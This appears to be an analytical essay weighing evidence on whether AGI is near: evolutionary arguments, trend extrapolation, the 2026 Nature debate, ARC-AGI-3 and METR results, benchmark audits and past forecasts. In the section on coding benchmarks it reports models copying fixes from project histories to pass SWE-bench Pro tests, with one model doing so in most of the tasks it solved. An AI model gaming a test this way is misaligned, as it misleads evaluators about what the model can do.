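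The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever intelligence requires, but not that other branches of life did. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Evolution therefore probably doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. It might need such luck to get from there to a human, since we know of only one case, although the first species to manage it may have stopped others from following.

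Timing provides another clue. Call a step in evolution *hard* if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen, they tend to be scattered at random over the habitable period. Humans appeared when roughly 80% of Earth's had passed, and the chance that *n* hard steps would all be over by then is about

0.8ⁿ

The chance is 21% for seven hard steps but about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. Our history therefore can't have depended on a long series of lucky accidents, though a few would be enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest there may have been none. On their account, humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for each stage. They offer this as a testable alternative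 and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* notes in that model's favour that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still raise our credence in human-level AI, and this seems right, though the increase should be modest. Engineers also have an advantage that the selection effect doesn't weaken. However unlikely human intelligence was to evolve, neuroscientists now have billions of brains to study. Brains are hard to understand, but what engineers learn from them could spare them much of the trial and error that evolution needed.

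### No known ceiling

Some sceptics accept that AGI is possible but expect progress to stop before it arrives. Alexander's reply to Pinker applies to them too: improvement will level off eventually, but nobody has a compelling reason to expect that to happen just short of the human level.

Chalmers makes a related argument about what would follow human-level AI. He calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Most computer programs are extendible, including those that learn, but human reproduction is not, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. If an extendible method produced human-level AI, more intelligent AI should follow soon afterwards. A sceptic who denies this has to suppose that people are about as intelligent as anything can easily become, or that we happen to be unable to build anything more intelligent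 than ourselves. Chalmers accepts that both are possible but finds neither very plausible.

We know of no ceiling on AI progress, but how strongly this suggests that AI will reach human level depends on how far it has to go. As an invented example, suppose today's best system scores 90 on some scale and the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 190. The chance that progress stops short of human level is only 10% if that level is 100, but 60% if it is 150. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already think AI is close to human level.

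Sceptics often say that every exponential eventually becomes a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The total number of cases in an epidemic does this as the disease runs out of people to infect. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the slogan technically true. It is also of little use for prediction. The curve

L / (1 + (L − 1)e^(−t))

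starts at 1 and levels off at L. At time 2 it has reached 6.9 if L is 100 and 7.4 if L is 10,000. By time 10 it has reached almost 100 in one case and about 6,900 in the other. Early data can hardly distinguish a curve that is about to flatten from one that will go on rising for a long time, so neither side can find the ceiling by looking at the graph.

The argument works well against a vague feeling that progress has to stop soon, and against the bold form of the no-superintelligence claim. It is weaker against critics such as Marcus and LeCun, who have given reasons to expect language models to fall short, including weights that stay fixed after training. A believer has to answer those reasons one by one.

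### Extending the trend

The argument from trends is the only one of the four that could help predict when AGI will arrive. Alexander argues that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, so we should expect the next few to be better still. Sarma and colleagues also think some of the trends behind this progress have predictive value. The supply of computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and investors are risking their own money. *Scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, have been fairly regular.

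A trend continues only if its causes do. Suppose that a model's score depends on the resources behind it like this:

score = a + b × log₁₀(resources)

Here b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in resources adds. If b is 10 and resources grow tenfold every two years, the score rises by 5 points a year. If tenfold growth starts to take six years, the score rises by only 1.7 points a year, even though each tenfold increase helps as much as before. If resources keep growing at the old rate but b drops to 2, the score rises by only 1 point a year. Scores can therefore rise in a straight line while the resources developers put in grow enormously. If a training run costs $1 billion and spending alone has to sustain tenfold growth every two years, a run ten years later would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Cheaper chips and better algorithms provide some of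 the growth, but they would have to provide a larger share as spending slowed.

The score also has to track the ability that people care about. Someone learning French from an app may gain 50 words a week, but if the app never tests listening, that progress is a poor guide to when they will be able to follow an argument in French. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts the scaling laws but argues that the available benchmarks similarly leave out some of what general intelligence needs. The general factor that Alexander cites partly answers this objection, because untested abilities may rise along with tested ones. But GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory shows that some abilities can lag far behind.

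Even a perfectly reliable trend can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive until someone decides which score counts as AGI. At 5 points a year, a target 20 points away would take four years to reach, and one 60 points away would take twelve. Extrapolation is good evidence that the models of 2027 will beat those of 2026 at the kinds of work developers measure, and a reason to doubt anyone who confidently expects a sudden halt. It is much weaker evidence about AGI in 2035, because the growth in inputs, the returns on them and the validity of the measure would all have to last longer. So it counts against the not-soon claim, but a chart alone doesn't show by how much.

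### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence. If they are right, the impossibility, wrong-method and not-soon claims are all false by their standard.

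The case starts from an informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. It doesn't require perfection or a human-like way of thinking, since no person is perfect and ours may not be the only kind of mind.

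Chen and his co-authors grade the evidence for general intelligence into three levels, according to Johnson (2026) in an article for the University of California. The lowest level is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and his co-authors think that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

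People who think doubt is no longer justified answer most objections by asking whether we would hold the same thing against a person. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories, and we still consider them intelligent. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took one. Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

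The chess master comparison shows that slow learning doesn't make an existing skill any worse. But if both players had to take up an unfamiliar game next week, the one who learns quickly would be far more useful, and many definitions of general intelligence include the ability to learn new things. The Hawking comparison is also imperfect, because he could learn from what happened around him and remember it the next day, which a model with fixed weights can do only through notes.

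Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that Chen and his co-authors mistake performance for generality. In the longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. They also point out that chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

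The pigeon example is a good warning against inferring a broad ability from success at one narrow task, but it is a weaker reply to evidence from dozens of fields, because the pigeons had no comparable range of abilities. The Turing test is only the lowest level of Chen's evidence, so its flaws don't undermine the evidence at the expert level. The reply is more persuasive when it cites models that do well under test conditions but badly when the conditions change slightly, because that is direct evidence against generality.

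Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Chen and his co-authors have redefined AGI. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But this definition is also about performance. A system that achieved its goals in nearly every environment would count as highly intelligent, however it worked internally. Current models fall short of this definition because they don't succeed in a wide enough range of environments.

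Several philosophers do care about the inner workings. Tim Maudlin argues in a comment on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question correctly without being intelligent, so good answers don't prove intelligence. He is right, but good answers can still be strong evidence of it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 words, so no system that fits inside the universe could store a separate answer to each. A language model has to produce its answers in a way that takes far less storage. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the whole claim depends on functionalism, roughly the theory that anything that does what a mind does is a mind. This objection matters to whether models think, but much less to whether they meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which a look-up table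 could satisfy if it did most people's jobs better than they do.

Much of the dispute is about definitions. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that Chen and his co-authors move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. A bright ten-year-old has general intelligence, but a machine with her abilities wouldn't be AGI, because it wouldn't match adults across nearly all intellectual tasks. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans.

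Suppose both sides agreed that a model solves olympiad problems, writes good code and answers expert questions in twenty fields, but forgets each job when it ends and sometimes makes mistakes that no child would make. Chen and his co-authors could call it AGI. Marcus couldn't, because he requires human-like reliability, and neither could Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition requires lasting memory. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. If it does, there may be no single answer to whether it has reached the human level. But the choice of definition can have commercial consequences. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed that an independent panel must verify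 any announcement by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

Even if both sides agreed on a definition of AGI, they would still disagree about how well models handle tasks unlike those they were trained on. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that models do generalise beyond their training data, and warns against concluding from a few failures that an ability is missing altogether. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that this generalisation is shallow. Experiments can settle this disagreement, but not the one over what "AGI" should mean.

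The *Nature* comment makes vague scepticism harder to defend. Someone who says that AGI won't arrive before 2040 now has to name something that current models can't do, and many sceptics can. The comment doesn't address scepticism about superintelligence, because it deliberately sets a standard no higher than human ability.

### Whether doubters have kept up

In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that doubt persists because most people haven't taken in what AI can already do. They have used a chatbot for trivial things, remember its failures from years ago and have never heard of coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. When an AI system sends them to a shop that has closed, they decide that AI is useless. He distinguishes this from two further failures: not seeing that AI will become much more capable, and not seeing that it will eventually do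 nearly everything better than people.

He cites no survey to support "most", but the description surely fits many people. Someone who doubts AGI only because a chatbot once failed at simple arithmetic has an outdated reason and should try a current model. The number of doubters is also poor evidence against AGI, since many of them may be judging systems that no longer exist.

The explanation doesn't fit the best-informed sceptics. Marcus and his co-authors acknowledge that models have solved open problems in mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems, so no demonstration of a new model would change their minds. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only what would happen next. Some people who aren't sceptics also see a serious gap in current AI. Nick Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence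 for decades, says in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026) that AI shows the first signs of improving itself, but he also compares using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

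## What test scores and real work show about general ability

By late 2026, AI systems scored almost perfectly on several tests they had recently done badly on, but they still did worse than people at much ordinary professional work. Each finding is evidence about whether AGI is near only if it would be more likely in one case than in the other. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that AGI is near if a system without general ability would struggle to get it, and a failure is stronger evidence that AGI is not near if a system close to general ability would probably have succeeded.

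### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, appeared in March 2026. It consists of simple, turn-based grid games, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those players.

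At the launch, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set of runs and 99.9% in another. The two September scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to choose its next move without seeing what it had been planning. The harness kept a record of moves and brief notes, but deleted the oldest entries once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score of an earlier model,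 GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses the model developer's method of summarising. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning switched off, well above its best score on the Standard harness.

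The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Many news reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the figures come from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for one summer. The Provider Adapter seems the better guide to what Astra can do, since human players also remember their thinking from the previous move. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

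The most surprising result was how quickly Astra learned. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning the games faster even after machines could finish them. This is good evidence against the view that AI systems always need far more experience than people to learn something new. Astra had a great deal of general training beforehand, but adults also bring a great deal of prior learning to an unfamiliar game.

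Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score, because the games used for scoring are hidden. Developers can still practise on 25 similar public games, however. The games are also small, with fixed rules and a definite end. This is one reason ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Success shows that a model can work out the rules of a small, closed world, but a system far from AGI might also be able to do that.

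### Longer tasks, completed half the time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's January 2026 table lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

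METR published a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

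A horizon of a week does not mean that a manager could hand a model a week's work and rely on the result. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. If b is 0.5, its 80% horizon is two and a half hours. These values of b are invented, but they show that the tasks a model can do reliably may be much shorter than the tasks it can do half the time.

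Unreliability matters less when answers are easy to check. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds half the time can keep trying, and ten independent attempts will almost always include a success. But if only an expert can recognise one, she has to read all ten. This is one reason AI has been much more useful in programming than in fields where mistakes are hard to spot.

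Newer models still have trouble with consistency. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and tested it on finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be as high as 91%, if every question were equally hard, or as low as 62.5%, if it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong. An accountant could work around the second pattern once she knew which questions to avoid, but the first would be harder to manage because any answer might be wrong.

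Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the METR chart also overstates how well models do outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data implied. He suggests that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer has to mark them.

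His explanation is plausible, and METR's recent changes to its tasks suggest that it shares some of the concern. But four months is a short time, and people tend to give better tools harder jobs. If OpenAI's staff gave Astra messy problems that they had not given to earlier models, measured success would rise slowly even if ability rose fast. Real use shows how useful AI is today better than tests do, but it is a worse measure of how quickly AI is improving unless someone holds the difficulty of the work constant.

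### When the score is wrong

Sceptics often dismiss high scores by arguing that the tests are bad. Audits of programming tests largely support that criticism, though some of the faults raise scores and others lower them.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI investigated the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need.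 For example, one problem's tests accepted a repair only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% figure applies to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate fix could pass any of those, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Scores were levelling off in early 2026 mostly because the models had few fair problems left to solve, but a sceptic might have concluded that progress in programming was levelling off too.

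*Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, pushes scores up. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, in places word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

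Landgrebe and Smith see such failures as cases of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, calls get shorter, but partly because staff hang up on difficult customers. They give several examples from AI. When researchers hid a wrong option from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This can raise the published score through luck alone. If 20 equally good versions get scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

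They also point to SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to be harder and to resist contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the harder tasks explain some of the gap. But their article, which dates from October 2026, leaves out the later improvement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The low scores at release were therefore not due to a lasting inability to write software the models hadn't seen.

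The later score has its own problems. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 30% were impossible to pass honestly, no model could honestly score above 70%, and a model scoring 80.3% would have to pass about a third of the broken tasks. One innocent explanation is that some of those tasks have tests lax enough to accept an incomplete repair. Models may also look up the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied repairs from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

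The coding company Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had looked up the answer in 63% of the tasks it solved, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor. When Cursor sealed the histories and restricted access to the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up answers to more than half of all the tasks, so a drop of only 14 points suggests it could solve most of those tasks without doing so. Training data may still have helped it, but 73% is about three times the score at release, so most of the improvement seems to have been real.

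### Problems with no answer to copy

Landgrebe and Smith predict that evaluations built from constantly renewed material will show that machines fail on anything missing from their training data. Developers can test this with unsolved problems in mathematics, which have no published answers to memorise.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved one such problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, any network that cannot be split in two by cutting a single link has a collection of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Training data no doubt gave the model many of the techniques it needed, as a mathematician's education does, but not the proof.

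OpenAI chose which successes to announce, so the case doesn't tell us how often the model fails at such problems. For some purposes, the failure rate matters little. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* observes that in tasks such as scientific breakthroughs, any success is transformative and a better success rate is a refinement. For example, a mathematician who settled one famous conjecture would have had a very successful career even after failing at fifty others.

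FrontierMath Tier 4 measures the share of research-level maths problems that a model solves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the test from problems with definite answers. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch had corrected the problems by then, so the two scores don't come from exactly the same test, but the corrections can't account for a rise of that size. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so contamination is harder to rule out here than for an open conjecture.

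Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, read literally, has already failed. They could reply that they meant material from the open world of people and organisms, and that mathematics is what they call a logic system, where they would expect computers to do well. That would save the prediction, but then no result in mathematics could count for or against their main argument.

Sceptics in general could better reply that mathematics and programming are special, because their answers are easy to check and so suit reinforcement learning. Both sides could have expected rapid progress in these fields once developers adopted that method. Evidence of general intelligence would also have to include success in tasks where nobody can check a million attempts.

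### Work that people have to judge

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the new tasks and said the models' failures didn't surprise him.

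Epoch AI got a similar result with its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them lead its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and its standard may be high, but this kind of test matters most if AGI is defined by the ability to do valuable work.

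AI agents show the same split between execution and judgement when they do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and they may have favoured their own approach. Still, the engineering alone would have been far beyond any model of 2023.

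The evidence from software companies is harder to read. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Sceptics may suspect that much of the extra code is worthless. But suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The total time falls to

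0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so releases rise by about 30%. Perfectly good code would give the same result if people still had to decide what to build, test it and agree to ship it. The flat downloads are more awkward for enthusiasts, because they suggest that users didn't much want the additional releases.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a 2025 finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. These figures are good evidence against the claim that machines already do most valuable work better than people, but weak evidence about whether they soon will. Acemoglu's figure is itself a forecast, and firms would have earned little from the models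 of 2025 whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

AI may already have had a large effect on work in AI laboratories. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

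### How far the results should move a doubter

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a woman gave AGI by 2036 a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. She thinks the year's gains in hidden games, mathematics and long tasks are three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, so her odds become 9 to 7, or 56%. She should not multiply by three for each kind of gain, which would take her to 92%, because the same improvements in the models probably produced all of them. She then learns that the best models failed at work requiring judgement, which she thinks is half as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Her odds fall to 9 to 14, or 39%.

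The ratios are invented, and reasonable people will choose others. But someone who still gives AGI by 2036 only a 1% chance after this evidence must have started at around 1% or lower, or given the failures far more weight than the gains. Anyone who, during 2026, became nearly certain of AGI must have started close to certainty or treated related results as independent.

These results weaken some sceptical claims more than others. After the hidden games and the new proof, it is very hard to maintain that language models with their present additions can only reproduce what they have seen. The bold claim that AI cannot exceed human ability is also weaker, at least in mathematics. The broad version of the wrong-method claim survives, and the judgement tasks are some of the best evidence for it. The claim that AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's strict sense will not arrive soon also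 survives, particularly for dates only a few years away. The results barely affect the argument that AGI is mathematically impossible, which never depended on test scores.

A test that could help show which side is right would track how often models produce usable work. Every six months, a group of firms and research institutes could supply a few hundred jobs that they had just finished and never published. Models and capable people new to the work would get the same files, without the finished work. The people who commissioned each job would then judge whether they could use each result as it stood, without knowing who had produced it. Each model would do every job five times to show how reliably it succeeds, and the organisers would use each job in only one round to keep developers from training on it.

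People who expect AGI soon should predict that the models will catch up with the newcomers within a few years, including on jobs that no program can grade. Marcus and his colleagues should predict that the gap will stay wide while scores in programming and mathematics keep rising. Before the first round, both sides would have to write down how large a gap they expect, because afterwards either could call almost any result a success.

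## How past doubts and past promises turned out

Both sides of the dispute over AGI claim to have the better record. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that people who predict an AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, claims that the same people have been right for over a decade and that the sceptics were wrong about pretty much everything. Over seventy years of AI research, both sides have made enough foolish remarks for either writer to find many examples of the other side's mistakes.

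A fairer comparison includes only claims that were specific, had a date and could be checked. That excludes "AI will change everything" and "deep learning is hitting a wall", the title of a 2022 article by Marcus. A claim that machines will *never* do something counts even without a date, because a single success would refute it. But it can never be confirmed, since a machine could still succeed later.

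### Promises that expired

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985 this was plainly false. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon and Newell were right that a machine could do it but wrong about the date by thirty years.

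Similar expectations preceded the funding cuts. In 1954 a computer translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, and one of the project's leaders said that machine translation in important fields might well be achieved within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 an American government committee found that machines still translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and most of the funding stopped. In a 1973 report that led to the British cuts, James Lighthill complained that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers that could converse and translate. The project ended without producing them, at about the time of the second slump.

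Company heads have made the same mistake more recently. In July 2020 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Those deadlines passed in July 2025 and April 2026. Few people would say that either prediction came true, although "smarter" is vague enough to leave room for dispute. The models of early 2026 couldn't learn a job the way a new employee does.

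### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) observes that 2027 was by then about six weeks away. He also notes that 2027 was only the authors' *modal* year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider one year the most likely and still think the event will probably happen after it. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, the scenario will have been wrong, but its authors' probabilities may have been reasonable.

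The AI Futures Project has publicly graded its own scenario, which few forecasters do. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), it estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65%, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would stretch to about 49, and the scenario would end in spring 2029. At 75%, it would end in autumn 2028. Either way, the scenario was too fast, but by much less than Simon's prediction was.

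AI 2027 forecast that AI would score 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* notes that the best models scored 80% in August and 82% in late September, and calls this remarkably close. The model that scored 82% was allowed to make several attempts and choose one; without that setting, it scored about 77%. But so many of the test's problems later proved faulty that a model could hardly have scored 85% legitimately, so the missed forecast is weak evidence about how fast AI was improving.

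After expecting too much AI progress in 2025, Lifland and colleagues expected too little in 2026. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before to calculate that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. The scenario didn't reach that point until five months later. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had written that better modelling left them somewhat more confident in their forecasts, but even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

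The five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. At the low end of METR's range, the lead would probably vanish. The new grade also covers only one quantity at one company, whereas the 65% was an average over many measures, so the scenario could be ahead on that quantity and behind on the others.

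Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, made earlier predictions in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. At the time, the best language models would still give a number when asked how many eyes a foot has. Bregman reports that he predicted that by 2026 hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots and that AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks. Both came true. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says a reader who missed the essay's date could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the years since. Alexander worked on AI 2027 and isn't a neutral judge, but the predictions were specific and most people in 2021 would have rejected them.

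Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. The predictions rated on track could still turn out to be wrong.

### The doubt about conversation

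In December 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could ever program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They gave three reasons: no known type of mathematical model fits a dialogue, dialogues vary too much for anyone to collect enough training data, and speakers leave much of their meaning implicit, so a machine couldn't fully recover it from the words. They expected machines to converse usefully only in highly restricted contexts.

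OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three years later, and it could hold a conversation about almost anything. Data proved a much smaller obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith thought. They had assumed that a machine could learn only from examples that someone had tagged with the right output. A language model can learn from untagged text because the next word serves as the right output, and the internet contains trillions of words.

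In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of character, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so a crude program sometimes fooled them, but they could usually detect it.

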